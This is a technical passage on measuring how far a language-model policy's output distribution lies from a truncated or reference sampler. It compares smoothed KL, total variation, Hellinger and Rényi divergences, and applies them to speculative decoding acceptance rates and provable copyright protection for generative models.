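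The choice can reverse the ranking of two policies. In this example, the reference is the nucleus sampler of case 1, with output mixing. The first policy applies best-of-16 to that sampler, so none of its mass falls outside the sampler's support. The second uses the sampler for half its outputs and the untruncated base for the rest, with no selection, so half its mass falls outside that support.

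| Mixing weight | Best of 16, inside the nucleus | Half truncated, half untruncated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.66 bits | 2.33 bits |
| 0.001 | 2.65 bits | 3.98 bits |

At ε = 0.01 the optimized policy looks further from the reference, and at 0.001 the unoptimized one does. Values at different ε are therefore comparable only when no mass escapes or when the escaped mass is also reported. Given the escaped mass $m$, a reader can convert a value under output mixing from one small ε to another by adding $m$ times the log of the ratio of the old ε to the new one. Two policies with the same escaped mass will differ by nearly the same amount at any small ε. For token mixing, the expected number of excluded tokens per output replaces $m$, and the length of the outputs also matters.

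A usable report therefore includes ε, whether the mixing was per token or per output, what went into the mixture, and the escaped mass alongside the result. For output mixing, reporting $m$ and the constant $C$ separately is even better, since neither depends on ε. Case 1 has $m = 1$ and $C = 0$, which shows that the policy is untruncated and unselected. Case 3 has $m = 0.01$ and $C = 0.32$ bits.

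Another way to avoid choosing ε by hand is to use whichever ε gives the smallest value. Martins and colleagues did this for their added constant and showed that finding the best one is a convex problem, so a routine search cannot stop at a local minimum that is worse than the best one. Finding the best ε for mixing in the base is also a convex problem. The smallest value cannot exceed the KL from the base or the KL from the truncated sampler, and with output mixing it does well on the test cases. Case 1 falls to zero at ε = 1, case 2 is unchanged, and case 3 gives the 0.32 bits of the untruncated base. Best-of-16 inside the nucleus gives 2.65 bits at ε = 0.

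Fitting ε gives each policy its own reference, so two fitted values are not distances from the same point, and the reference can shift during a training run. Fitting ε also doesn't settle whether to mix per token or per output. For the two nucleus samplers with slightly different masks, the best ε gives 48 bits with output mixing and 7.2 bits with token mixing.

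## Total variation distance

Total variation distance (TV) has no mixing weight to choose, and it needs only the policy's and the reference's own probabilities. It always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the two supports are. It has three equivalent forms:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,q)=\tfrac12\sum_y|\pi(y)-q(y)|=\max_A\,[\pi(A)-q(A)]=1-\sum_y\min\{\pi(y),q(y)\}.$$

The three expressions agree because each equals the excess, which is the total probability the policy adds to the outputs it makes likelier than the reference does. Both distributions sum to 1, so the policy falls short of the reference by the same total on the remaining outputs. The absolute differences count both the excess and the shortfall, so half their sum is the excess. The set of outputs with an excess has the largest gap of any event $A$, since adding other outputs cannot widen the gap and removing any narrows it. Subtracting the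 excess from the policy leaves the smaller of the two probabilities at every output, so the minima sum to one minus the excess.

TV also measures how well anyone can tell two samplers apart from a single output. If a fair coin decides which sampler produces the output, the best possible guess is right with probability $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$. In case 3, where 1% of the policy's outputs are a forbidden string, TV is 0.01 and the best guess is right 50.5% of the time.

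### Which divergences stay finite

Like the skew divergence, TV and KL are f-divergences, averages of a convex function $f$ of the probability ratio $t$, with $f(1)=0$. When supports differ, the average needs extra terms. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, give the general formula, which in the notation used here is

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,q)=\sum_{\pi,q>0}q(y)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\right)+f(0)\,q(\pi=0)+f'(\infty)\,m.$$

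Here $q(\pi=0)$ is the probability the reference assigns to outputs that the policy never produces, $m$ is the escaped mass, and $f'(\infty)$, the slope at infinity, is the limit of $f(t)/t$ as $t$ grows.

For KL, $f(t)=t\log t$, so $f(0)$ is zero and the slope at infinity is infinite. Swapping the arguments of KL gives $f(t)=-\log t$, whose slope at infinity is zero but whose value at zero is infinite, so the swapped KL is infinite whenever the policy drops something that the reference can produce. For TV, $f(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$, and both the value at zero and the slope at infinity are one half.

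A divergence stays finite under every change of support exactly when $f(0)$ and $f'(\infty)$ are both finite. If either is infinite, two distributions with the wrong mismatch make the divergence infinite. If both are finite, convexity keeps $f(t)$ below the line $(1-t)f(0)$ for ratios under 1 and below $(t-1)f'(\infty)$ for ratios over 1. *Csiszár indices and interpolating copulas* (2026) sums these two lines over all outputs to get

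$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,q)\le\big(f(0)+f'(\infty)\big)\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi,q).$$

Distributions with no outputs in common reach the maximum, $f(0)+f'(\infty)$, which is 1 for TV.

By this inequality, any f-divergence with a maximum of 1 is at most 0.01 in case 3, however rare the forbidden string is under the base. Switching from TV to another bounded f-divergence therefore cannot make the escape stand out. Bröcker (2009), in *A Lower Bound on Arbitrary f-Divergences in Terms of the Total Variation*, proved that every f-divergence is also at least some monotone function of TV, and remarked that the result is probably already known because the proof is easy.

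The sum $f(0)+f'(\infty)$ is a property of the divergence, but the slope alone is not. Adding $b(t-1)$ to $f$, for any constant $b$, leaves every value of the divergence unchanged, because probabilities sum to 1. It raises the slope by $b$ and lowers $f(0)$ by $b$. TV therefore has many valid functions, which divide the same total differently. In case 3:

| Function for TV | Slope at infinity | From the escaped 1% | From all other outputs | TV |
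|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12\lvert t-1\rvert$ | ½ | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| $\max(t-1,0)$ | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| $\max(1-t,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

So a divergence can have a slope of zero and still count escapes. With $\max(1-t,0)$, the escape appears as probability missing from everything else. Comparing slopes across papers requires checking the normalization first. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, require $f$ and its slope to be zero at $t=1$, which gives TV a slope of zero at infinity. (The function they print for TV, $|t-1|-(t-1)$, gives twice the distance. Sason and Verdú also use twice TV, but deliberately.) The test for finiteness does not depend on the convention, because no choice of $b$ can make an infinite slope finite.

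### What saturation does to bit counts

Conditioning the base on an event of probability $2^{-k}$ raises that event's probability to 1, an excess of $1-2^{-k}$, so

$$\mathrm{TV}=1-2^{-k}.$$

One bit of selection gives a TV of 0.5, two bits give 0.75, and ten bits give 0.999, which is already close to the maximum of 1. A policy with thirty bits of selection is a thousand times more selective than one with twenty, but their TVs are 0.999999999 and 0.99999905, so distinguishing them requires measuring TV to about one part in a million.

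Inverting the formula gives $k=\log_2\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{TV}}$, which converts TV back to bits but cannot restore lost precision. If an analyst knows only that TV is within 0.001 of 0.999, the selection could be 9 bits or any larger number. Rounding can also lose this precision. Single-precision arithmetic stores $1-2^{-30}$ as exactly 1, and the 16-bit bfloat16 format common in language models rounds even $1-2^{-10}$ to 1. Software should therefore store the sum of minima, $1-\mathrm{TV}$, rather than TV. This avoids the rounding problem, but such a small overlap is still difficult to estimate from samples.

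For best-of-n, replace each output by its rank $u$ between 0 and 1, as in the derivation of its KL. The ratio of policy to base is $nu^{n-1}$, which passes 1 at $u^*=n^{-1/(n-1)}$. Outputs above that rank have probability $1-(u^*)^n$ under the policy and $1-u^*$ under the base. The difference is

$$\mathrm{TV}=u^*-(u^*)^n=\left(1-\frac1n\right)n^{-1/(n-1)}.$$

Mroueh lists the same expression as an upper bound that also holds when scores tie. For n = 16, $u^*$ is 0.831, so best-of-16 makes the top 17% of outputs more likely, and TV is 0.78. For n = 1,024, TV is 0.992.

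These values also do not convert reliably into bits. Best-of-1,024 and conditioning on an event of probability 1 in 129 both have a TV of 0.992, but their KLs are 8.56 and 7.0 bits, respectively. The inverted formula is exact only for a policy that keeps some outputs in their base proportions and discards the rest.

In case 1, the policy is the untruncated base and the reference is a nucleus sampler. Rescaling raises the probability of every surviving token, so only the removed tokens are more probable under the base. TV between a distribution and its truncated version therefore equals the mass that truncation removes, as *Fast Collaborative Inference via Distributed Speculative Decoding* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves. At a kept mass of 0.95, TV is 0.05 per token. The same argument applies to whole outputs, where TV equals the escaped mass, which is practically 1.

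So TV gives a policy with no selection a value close to the maximum, well above its value for the policy with 20 bits of real selection. TV is also symmetric, so its value is the same whether the base is the policy and the nucleus sampler is the reference, or the reverse. KL is infinite when the base is the policy and 74 bits when the nucleus sampler is the policy.

### What a TV value implies about KL

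Some statements about bits do survive. The best-known is Pinsker's inequality, which in nats is $\mathrm{KL}\ge2\,\mathrm{TV}^2$. Since TV cannot exceed 1, Pinsker's inequality can never establish more than 2 nats, or 2.89 bits. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality has no such ceiling:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)\ge\log\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{TV}^2}.$$

Its proof uses the overlap coefficient $\rho=\sum_y\sqrt{\pi(y)q(y)}$. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) derives $\mathrm{TV}^2\le1-\rho^2$ in one line from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Since $\rho$ is the average of $\sqrt{q/\pi}$ under the policy $\pi$, and the log of an average is at least the average of the log, $\log\rho\ge-\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}$. Combining the two inequalities gives $\mathrm{TV}^2\le1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$.

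Pinsker's inequality is stronger than Bretagnolle–Huber until TV reaches about 0.893, where both give 1.594 nats (2.3 bits). *On f-Divergences* (2018) reports this crossing point. Bretagnolle–Huber is surprisingly good for heavy selection. When TV is close to 1, $1-\mathrm{TV}^2$ is close to $2(1-\mathrm{TV})$, so for conditioning at $k$ bits the bound is only about one bit short.

TV also gives a lower bound on the max-divergence, the log of the largest ratio of policy to reference probability. If the policy never makes an output more than $M$ times likelier than the reference does, then the smaller of the two probabilities is always at least $\pi(y)/M$. Summing over outputs gives $1-\mathrm{TV}\ge1/M$, or

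$$D_\infty(\pi\,\|\,q)\ge\log\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{TV}}.$$

Conditioning attains this bound. The table compares both kinds of bound with the true values, using the larger of the two KL bounds. All values except TV are in bits.

| Case | TV | KL at least | True KL | Max-divergence at least | True max-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No selection | Almost 1 | 73 | Infinite | 74 | Infinite |
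| 2. Event of probability $2^{-20}$ | 0.999999 | 19.0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2. Best of 16 | 0.78 | 1.75 | 2.65 | 2.18 | 4 |
| 2. Best of 1,024 | 0.992 | 6.02 | 8.56 | 7.02 | 10 |
| 3. Escape | 0.01 | 0.0003 | Infinite | 0.0145 | Infinite |

The bounds are valid in every row, but they are least useful when mass has escaped, which is when a substitute is most needed. They apply to KL from the same reference as the TV value, and that KL is infinite once any mass escapes. In case 1, the lower bound of 73 bits is correct, but the KL it bounds is infinite, and the bound implies nothing about selection from the base, which is zero.

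The triangle inequality converts a distance from the truncated reference $q$ into a lower bound on the distance from the base $p$, $\mathrm{TV}(\pi,p)\ge\mathrm{TV}(\pi,q)-\mathrm{TV}(q,p)$, where the last term is the dropped mass. This bound can be useful at a single step. For example, if TV from the truncated distribution is 0.5 and truncation dropped 0.05, then TV from the base is at least 0.45, and KL from the base is at least 0.58 bits. Over 1,000 tokens, however, the dropped mass is nearly 1, so the lower bound on TV is close to zero or negative.

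In the other direction there is no bound at all. However small TV is, as long as it is above zero, KL can be as large as you like. Take two policies and compare both with the untruncated base:

- Policy A keeps the better-scoring half of the base's outputs. Its TV is 0.5 and its KL is 1 bit.
- Policy B samples from the base half the time. The other half of the time it writes one fixed passage, to which the base gives probability $2^{-100}$ (100 tokens at an average of one bit each). Its TV is also 0.5, but the passage contributes $0.5\times99$ bits to KL and the remaining outputs subtract half a bit, for a total of 49 bits.

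If the passage were ten times longer, policy B's KL would be 499 bits. If a truncated reference excluded the passage, KL would be infinite. TV would be 0.5 in both cases, because it measures how much probability has moved, not how unlikely the passage was under the reference.

A small TV does not guarantee a small KL divergence. *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2024) adds a wide Gaussian with weight $w$ to a much narrower one and compares the mixture with the narrow Gaussian. TV is at most $w$, but for suitable widths KL is at least $1/(2\sqrt w)-1.22$ nats. With $w=0.0001$, KL is at least about 70 bits.

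Total variation gives an upper bound on KL if the reference assigns every output at least some minimum probability $q_{\min}$. Sason and Verdú quote a result of Csiszár and Talata that amounts to $\mathrm{KL}\le4\,\mathrm{TV}^2/q_{\min}$ nats. The bound doesn't apply to a truncated reference, whose minimum probability is zero, and using the untruncated base instead helps little. In case 3, the base assigns the forbidden string probability $10^{-12}$, so the bound is at least 400 million nats, while the true KL from the base is 0.22 nats.

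For small changes spread over ordinary tokens, though, KL and TV can track each other closely. *Polynomial Context-Truncation Sensitivity in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compared the predictions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with and without part of its context, after mixing in a uniform distribution at weights from 0.01% to 30%. KL grew in proportion to the square of TV at every weight. The paper's proof of that relation requires TV to be at most half the smallest token probability, which is almost impossible if even one token has probability $10^{-9}$.

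### Acceptance rates in speculative decoding

TV has an exact practical meaning in speculative decoding, a way of making a large model generate text faster. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) introduced the method. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model checks them all in one pass. If the draft gives a proposed token $x$ probability $d(x)$ and the target gives it $r(x)$, the system accepts it with probability $\min(1,r(x)/d(x))$. On a rejection it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the target's excess over the draft, rescaled to sum to 1. The result has exactly the target's distribution. The expected acceptance rate is

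$$\sum_x d(x)\min\left(1,\frac{r(x)}{d(x)}\right)=\sum_x\min\{d(x),r(x)\}=1-\mathrm{TV}(d,r).$$

This holds for truncated distributions too, even when the KL divergence is infinite, because top-k, nucleus and greedy decoding all amount to sampling from an adjusted distribution. If the draft is the target's distribution after nucleus truncation with a kept mass of 0.95, the system accepts 95% of proposals. Every replacement comes from outside the nucleus, because the target's excess consists entirely of the removed tokens. If instead the target is truncated and the draft is not, the system again accepts 95% of proposals and rejects those outside the nucleus.

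Zheng and colleagues use this to reduce the data a phone must send when it runs the draft model and a base station runs the target. The phone truncates the draft distribution and sends only the values for the tokens it keeps. By the triangle inequality, truncation changes the acceptance rate by at most the probability mass it drops, and the rate can rise if the target assigns high probability to the remaining tokens. In their experiments with a draft model of 68 million parameters and a target of 7 billion, keeping 320 of 32,000 tokens retained about 85% of the draft's probability. The bound therefore allows the acceptance rate to change by up to about 0.15, but the measured rate hardly changed. It dropped noticeably only when they kept 32 tokens.

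Acceptance rates also provide an estimate of TV between real models. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) recorded nearly 100,000 proposals from a draft model with 1 billion parameters to a target with 7 billion. The mean acceptance probability was 0.54, which implies an average TV of about 0.46 per token. Mean acceptance ranged from 0.52 on mathematics to 0.57 on chat. The standard deviation was 0.45, close to the largest possible for that mean, so most proposals must have been either nearly certain to be accepted or nearly certain to be rejected.

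If acceptance is the goal, TV looks like the natural loss for training a draft model. In *LK Losses*, Samarin, Krutikov and colleagues (2026) illustrate the advantage by fitting a single bell curve to a mixture of several. Minimizing TV gives an overlap of 60.2%, compared with 50.2% for KL with the mixture as its first argument and 50.8% with the arguments swapped. They also encountered infinite KL from target to draft with a popular kind of draft model that covers only the most frequent tokens. The usual fix is to remove the tokens the draft lacks from the target before training. TV doesn't require this fix because a token the draft cannot propose adds nothing to the overlap.

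But saturation makes TV hard to train on. An untrained draft model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary and barely overlaps with the target, so TV is close to 1 and almost flat. By Samarin and colleagues' scaling estimates, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a target concentrated on 10 of them, the gradient of TV is around 10,000 times smaller than that of KL. One of their remedies is to minimize $-\log(1-\mathrm{TV})$, the same quantity that bounds the max-divergence from below. Its gradient points in the same direction as TV's but is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\mathrm{TV})$, which offsets TV's small gradient at the start of training. Their other remedy, which generally did better, starts with mostly KL and shifts towards TV as acceptance improves. Across six target models, the new losses raised the average number of tokens accepted per pass by up to 8–10% over training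 on KL.

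## Hellinger distance and Rényi divergences of order below one

Hellinger distance saturates as total variation distance does, though half as fast, and a logarithm turns it into a quantity in bits with no ceiling. It starts from the overlap coefficient used in the proof of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality,

$$\rho=\sum_y\sqrt{\pi(y)\,q(y)},$$

which is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they have no outputs in common. An output that only one of them can produce adds nothing to the sum. The squared Hellinger distance is $H^2=1-\rho$.

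Some authors use twice this value. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) sum the squares $(\sqrt{\pi}-\sqrt{q})^2$ in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, which gives $2-2\rho$, and Mroueh does the same. A reported squared Hellinger distance above 1 may therefore be correct under this convention.

Take the base conditioned on an event of probability $2^{-k}$. Each surviving output is $2^k$ times likelier than under the base, so it adds $2^{k/2}$ times its base probability to the overlap. The base probabilities of the survivors total $2^{-k}$, which gives

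$$\rho=2^{-k/2},\qquad H^2=1-2^{-k/2},\qquad -2\log_2(1-H^2)=k.$$

At 20 bits, $H^2$ is 0.999, a value TV reaches at 10 bits. The last expression gives exactly 20 bits. It is the Rényi divergence of order ½, which belongs to the same family as KL.

### The family and its orders

For any positive order α other than 1, the Rényi divergence is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_y\pi(y)^\alpha q(y)^{1-\alpha}.$$

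Setting α to ½ turns the sum into ρ and the factor in front into −2. To compare the formula with KL, write $\ell(y)=\log_2\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}$ for the log ratio of an output. In bits,

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,q)=-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[2^{-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(y)}\right].$$

KL divergence averages $\ell$, whereas Rényi divergences of order below one average a quantity that shrinks as $\ell$ grows. An output the reference cannot produce adds zero to that average, so the average stays finite.

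Orders 0, 1 and infinity are defined by limits because the formula does not cover them directly. As α approaches 1 from below, the divergence becomes KL. As α grows without bound, it becomes the max-divergence. At order zero it is $-\log q(\pi>0)$, minus the log of the probability that the reference gives to the outputs the policy can produce. If the policy is the reference conditioned on an event, its support is that event, so the order-zero divergence is correctly minus the log of the event's probability. But a policy that ends in an untruncated softmax can produce every output, so its order-zero divergence is 0 however hard someone has optimized it.

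Van Erven and Harremoës prove that Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, so every order below one gives a lower bound on KL from the same reference. Between orders 0 and 1, the divergence stays constant only if the policy is the reference conditioned on some event. If the values at two such orders differ, then the policy has done something other than filter the reference's outputs.

At order ½ that lower bound is at least as good as Bretagnolle–Huber, because the inequality $\mathrm{TV}^2\le1-\rho^2$ implies

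$$\mathrm{KL}\ \ge\ D_{1/2}\ \ge\ \log\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{TV}^2}.$$

For best-of-1,024, whose KL is 8.56 bits, the best bound from TV was 6.02 bits, and $D_{1/2}$ is 8.00.

### Which orders survive truncation

A Rényi divergence of order $\alpha < 1$ is infinite only if the policy and the reference have no outputs in common. At order one and above, any escaped mass (policy probability on outputs to which the reference assigns zero) makes it infinite. The divergence raises the reference's probability to the power $1-\alpha$, so a zero probability contributes nothing to the sum when $\alpha < 1$ but makes it infinite when $\alpha > 1$. Choosing a finite order is therefore not enough, because escaped mass makes the divergences of order 1.01 and order 2 infinite, just as it does KL.

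Software can hide an infinite divergence. In an example from van Erven and Harremoës, the policy gives probability ½ to each of two outputs and the reference always produces the first, so the order-2 divergence is infinite. But a program that samples from the reference and averages the squared ratio never draws the second output. It gets an average of ¼ and reports log₂ ¼, or −2 bits. A negative divergence is an obvious bug. But if the policy put only a little probability on outputs the reference never produces, and also favored some of the reference's outputs over others, the same program would print a plausible positive number.

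Disjoint supports are rare in practice, because an untruncated policy overlaps with every sampler. They can occur when both the policy and the reference are truncated, for example if the policy opens every answer with a token that the reference's grammar forbids. If the reference uses greedy decoding, the divergence is finite as long as the policy sometimes produces the greedy output. When the policy does so with probability $g$, $D_{1/2}$ is $\log_2(1/g)$. This is about 32 bits if the policy is the untruncated base model and the greedy output has 100 tokens with probability 0.8 each.

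### Best-of-n at any order

The rank density used earlier for KL and TV, $nu^{n-1}$, also gives best-of-n at every order, because the sum becomes an integral over ranks:

$$\int_0^1\left(nu^{n-1}\right)^\alpha du=\frac{n^\alpha}{\alpha(n-1)+1},\qquad D_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\frac{\alpha(n-1)+1}{n^\alpha}.$$

Mroueh derives this formula as an upper bound which, like the one for KL, is exact when scores have no ties. At order ½ it simplifies to

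$$D_{1/2}=2\log_2\frac{n+1}{2\sqrt n}\ \text{bits},\qquad H^2=\frac{(\sqrt n-1)^2}{n+1}.$$

(Mroueh's entry for Hellinger distance is twice this $H^2$, and gives 1.06 for n = 16.)

For best-of-n sampling with n = 16, the order-½ divergence is 2.17 bits and KL is 2.65 bits. For n = 1,024, they are 8.00 and 8.56 bits. The order-½ divergence is lower because selection changes the probabilities of winning outputs by different amounts. A winner of unremarkable rank has a small or negative log ratio, and the Rényi average gives such outputs the most weight. The gap grows with n but never exceeds 0.56 bits, so when no output falls outside the reference distribution's support, the order-½ divergence is a good measure of the selection that best-of-n applies.

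The table gives the values from each case's reference. Everything except $H^2$ is in bits.

| Case | $H^2$ | Order 0 | Order 0.1 | Order ½ | Order 0.9 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No selection | Almost 1 | 0 | 8.2 | 74 | 666 | Infinite |
| 2. Event of probability $2^{-20}$ | 0.999 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2. Best of 16 | 0.53 | 0 | 1.02 | 2.17 | 2.58 | 2.65 |
| 2. Best of 1,024 | 0.94 | 0 | 6.32 | 8.00 | 8.48 | 8.56 |
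| 3. Escape | 0.005 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0145 | 0.13 | Infinite |

### The order sets the price of removed tokens

Case 1, the untruncated base against a nucleus sampler, is where the choice of order matters most. With a kept mass of $Z$, a token of base probability $p$ has probability $p/Z$ under the reference if it survives, and adds nothing to the sum if it does not. For one token the sum is therefore

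$$\sum_{\text{kept}}p^\alpha\left(\frac pZ\right)^{1-\alpha}=Z^{\alpha-1}\sum_{\text{kept}}p=Z^\alpha,\qquad D_\alpha=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\log\frac1Z.$$

At a kept mass of $Z = 0.95$, $\log_2(1/Z)$ is 0.074 bits. Since the kept mass is the same at every step, the sum over whole outputs of 1,000 tokens is $Z^{1000\alpha}$, and the divergence is 1,000 times larger than for one token. It is 8.2 bits at order 0.1, 74 bits at order ½ and 666 bits at order 0.9, even though the policy has selected nothing.

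A symmetry explains the factor in front. Van Erven and Harremoës show that for orders between 0 and 1,

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,q)=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,D_{1-\alpha}(q\,\|\,\pi).$$

If the kept mass is constant, the nucleus sampler is the base distribution conditioned on every token being in the nucleus, so its Rényi divergence from the base is 74 bits at every order. Swapping the two distributions multiplies this value by $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. The order α therefore sets the penalty for removed tokens, much as ε does under smoothing, and the penalty goes to infinity as α approaches 1.

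The choice of order can also reverse a ranking, as it does for the two policies whose ranking changed with ε. The first applies best-of-16 inside the nucleus sampler, and the second uses the sampler for half its outputs and the untruncated base for the rest. The best-of-16 policy is farther from the sampler at low orders, but the mixture is farther once the order is slightly above 0.7. At order ½, best-of-16 is 2.17 bits from the sampler and the mixture is 1.00 bits from it, while at order 0.9 the distances are 2.58 bits for best-of-16 and 9.0 bits for the mixture.

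Order ½ is the natural default because it is the only order at which swapping the arguments leaves the divergence unchanged. It gives 74 bits for the truncation whether the policy or the reference is truncated. This choice is reasonable, but it is still a convention. Because the divergence is symmetric, an analyst who sees only the 74 bits can't tell whether the policy is narrower or wider than the reference.

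A very low order reduces the divergence that truncation adds, but it also reduces the divergence that selection adds. As α goes to zero, $D_\alpha/\alpha$ tends to KL with its arguments swapped, a limit that Mroueh derives from the symmetry. Swapped KL measures bits of selection poorly. For best-of-n it is $n-1-\log n$ nats, which is 17.6 bits for n = 16 and 1,466 bits for n = 1,024. In case 1, swapped KL is 74 bits. The symmetry then implies that at every order strictly between 0 and 1, the unselected base in case 1 scores higher than best-of-16 does in case 2, so no choice of α fixes case 1.

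Reporting the Rényi divergence at both order ½ and order 0.9 helps readers tell whether a large value comes from filtering or from outputs that the reference never produces. Van Erven and Harremoës bound the ratio between the divergences at any two orders below one, and by their bound the divergence at order 0.9 is between one and nine times the divergence at order ½. The ratio is exactly 1 for pure conditioning and 1.2 for best-of-16. It is exactly 9 for Case 1 and for any other policy that becomes the reference once its escaped outputs are removed and the rest rescaled. No fixed multiple of the order-½ divergence bounds KL, which can be infinite while the order-½ divergence is tiny.

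In case 3, for example, the policy is the reference scaled down to 0.99 everywhere except on the forbidden string, so the calculation for case 1 applies with 0.99 in place of the kept mass. At order ½ the divergence is 0.0145 bits, whether the string's base probability is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. Raising the divergence for the escape to 6.64 bits requires an order α of about 0.998, at which the divergence for case 1 is roughly 34,000 bits.

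This is a general weakness of low orders, and it does not depend on truncation. A weighted geometric mean of two probabilities is never smaller than the lesser of them, so the sum in the definition is at least $1-\mathrm{TV}$, and

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,q)\le\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{TV}}.$$

Policies A and B have the same TV from the base but KLs of 1 and 49 bits. At order ½, the Rényi divergence from the base is 1 bit for both. Order 0.9 separates them, at 1 and 9 bits, but policy B's divergence would stay at 9 bits even if the fixed passage it writes half the time were ten times longer. Taking the logarithm recovers the count only when nearly all of the policy's outputs are rare under the base. When only some are, the ordinary outputs dominate the average.

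### Copy protection as a bit budget

Both $-\log(1-\mathrm{TV})$ and $-2\log(1-H^2)$ appear as budgets in a method for keeping generative models from reproducing copyrighted training data. The link is a result that van Erven and Harremoës give for every order, and which at order ½ is

$$D_{1/2}(\pi\,\|\,q)=\min_R\big[\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,\pi)+\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,q)\big].$$

The order-½ divergence is the smallest total KL from any third distribution $R$ to the two being compared. The best $R$ is their geometric mean, $\sqrt{\pi q}$, rescaled to sum to 1. It gives zero probability to any output that has zero probability under either distribution. In case 3 the best $R$ is the reference itself, which gives the forbidden string zero probability. This is another way to see why the string adds so little to the divergence.

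Copyright protection needs a distribution that drops whatever only one model would generate. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) start from the US legal requirement that a plaintiff show both that the defendant had access to the work and that the new work is substantially similar to it. They therefore compare the deployed model, which is the policy, with a "safe" model trained without the work, which is the reference. A model is $k$-near access-free if, for every copyrighted work and every prompt, its divergence from the safe model for that work is at most $k$ bits. The definition uses either max-divergence or KL.

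Training one safe model per work would be hopelessly expensive. Their algorithm needs only two models in all:

1. Split the training data into two halves, so that each copyrighted work appears in only one of them.
2. Train a model on each half, $q_1$ and $q_2$. For any given work, one of the two has never seen it and can serve as the safe model.
3. Deploy a combination of the two. To limit the max-divergence, use the smaller of the two probabilities for each output, rescaled. To limit KL, use the rescaled geometric mean.

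One way to combine $q_1$ and $q_2$ is to take the smaller of their two probabilities for each output and divide by the sum of these minimums, which is $1-\mathrm{TV}(q_1,q_2)$. The combined model then gives each output at most $1/(1-\mathrm{TV}(q_1,q_2))$ times the probability that either model gives it, so the budget is $-\log(1-\mathrm{TV}(q_1,q_2))$ bits. No other combination has a smaller budget, because if a model's probabilities never exceed $2^k$ times the smaller of the two, summing over outputs gives $1\le2^k(1-\mathrm{TV}(q_1,q_2))$. If the models are combined by their normalized geometric mean instead, its KL divergences from $q_1$ and $q_2$ add up to $-2\log(1-H^2)$, so neither can exceed that amount.

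Vyas and colleagues illustrate this with two models that have each memorized a different work. Each model outputs its memorized work half the time and otherwise samples from a distribution that both have learned. Neither ever outputs the other's work, so the KL between them is infinite, but TV and $H^2$ are both ½. Either way of combining the models leaves only the shared distribution, whose KL from each model is 1 bit. The budget from TV is exactly 1 bit, while the budget from $H^2$ is twice that because it limits the sum of the two KLs.

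A max-divergence budget of $k$ bits guarantees, for every event $E$, that

$$\pi(E)\le2^k\,q_{\text{safe}}(E).$$

Let $E$ be the event that the output is substantially similar to this novel. If the safe model would produce such output by accident with probability $2^{-100}$ and the budget is 1 bit, the deployed model does so with probability at most $2^{-99}$. The guarantee is relative to the safe model, which will also copy the text if a user pastes it into the prompt and asks for it back. Vyas and colleagues accept that outcome.

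A KL budget gives a weaker guarantee because KL is an average. The guarantee also requires the log ratio to stay close to its mean except with some probability δ, which is added to the bound. Case 3 shows why this condition matters, since its KL from the untruncated base is small despite the forbidden string.

The budgets for real language models were small. Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of models on separate parts of C4, a large collection of web text, and combined them token by token. With 350 million parameters, the average budget was 0.228 bits per token for the max-divergence and 0.058 for KL, compared with an average entropy of about 3.2 bits per token. With 125 million parameters, the budgets were larger, at 0.508 bits for the max-divergence and 0.166 for KL. The combined models also predicted text slightly better than either of their parts. Extrapolating roughly from the larger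 models' max-divergence budget, a 100-token passage would have a budget of 23 bits, compared with more than 300 bits of surprise under the safe model. This assumes that the passage is about as surprising as average text and that the budgets stay near their mean. The experiment does not establish either assumption for a memorized passage.

Sampling from the combined distribution over whole outputs is difficult, so they also propose a simpler method. It draws an output from a model trained on all the data and rejects the output if this model gives it more than $2^k$ times the probability that either half-data model does. If a share ν of outputs passes, the final budget is $k+\log_2(1/\nu)$ bits. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, after adding many copies of two extra images. With a threshold of 500 bits, the filter rejected 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 images that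 passed was a copy. A budget of 500 bits is large but still useful, because they estimate that a typical image has a probability of around $2^{-7680}$.

Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, shows that near access-freeness can permit verbatim copying. One reason is that the budget depends on the prompt. Suppose the training procedure also builds a lookup table from each work's ideas to its text, and a user prompts the model with the ideas of one work. The half-data model trained on that work outputs its text with probability 1. If the other half-data model would output the same text with probability $2^{-300}$, that text is the only output both can produce, and rescaling raises its probability to 1. The theorem still holds, because TV is almost 1 and the budget is 300 bits, but a budget that large allows the text to be copied with certainty. An average over random prompts from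 the training data, like the one for C4, could easily miss such a prompt.

A small budget on every prompt isn't sufficient either. For any $k > 0$, Cohen constructs models that stay within $k$ bits of pure coin flips on every prompt, yet let a user recover the entire training set with high probability. Each answer can leak up to $k$ bits, so the user asks more questions, and the number needed grows only polynomially with the length of the data and with $1/k$.

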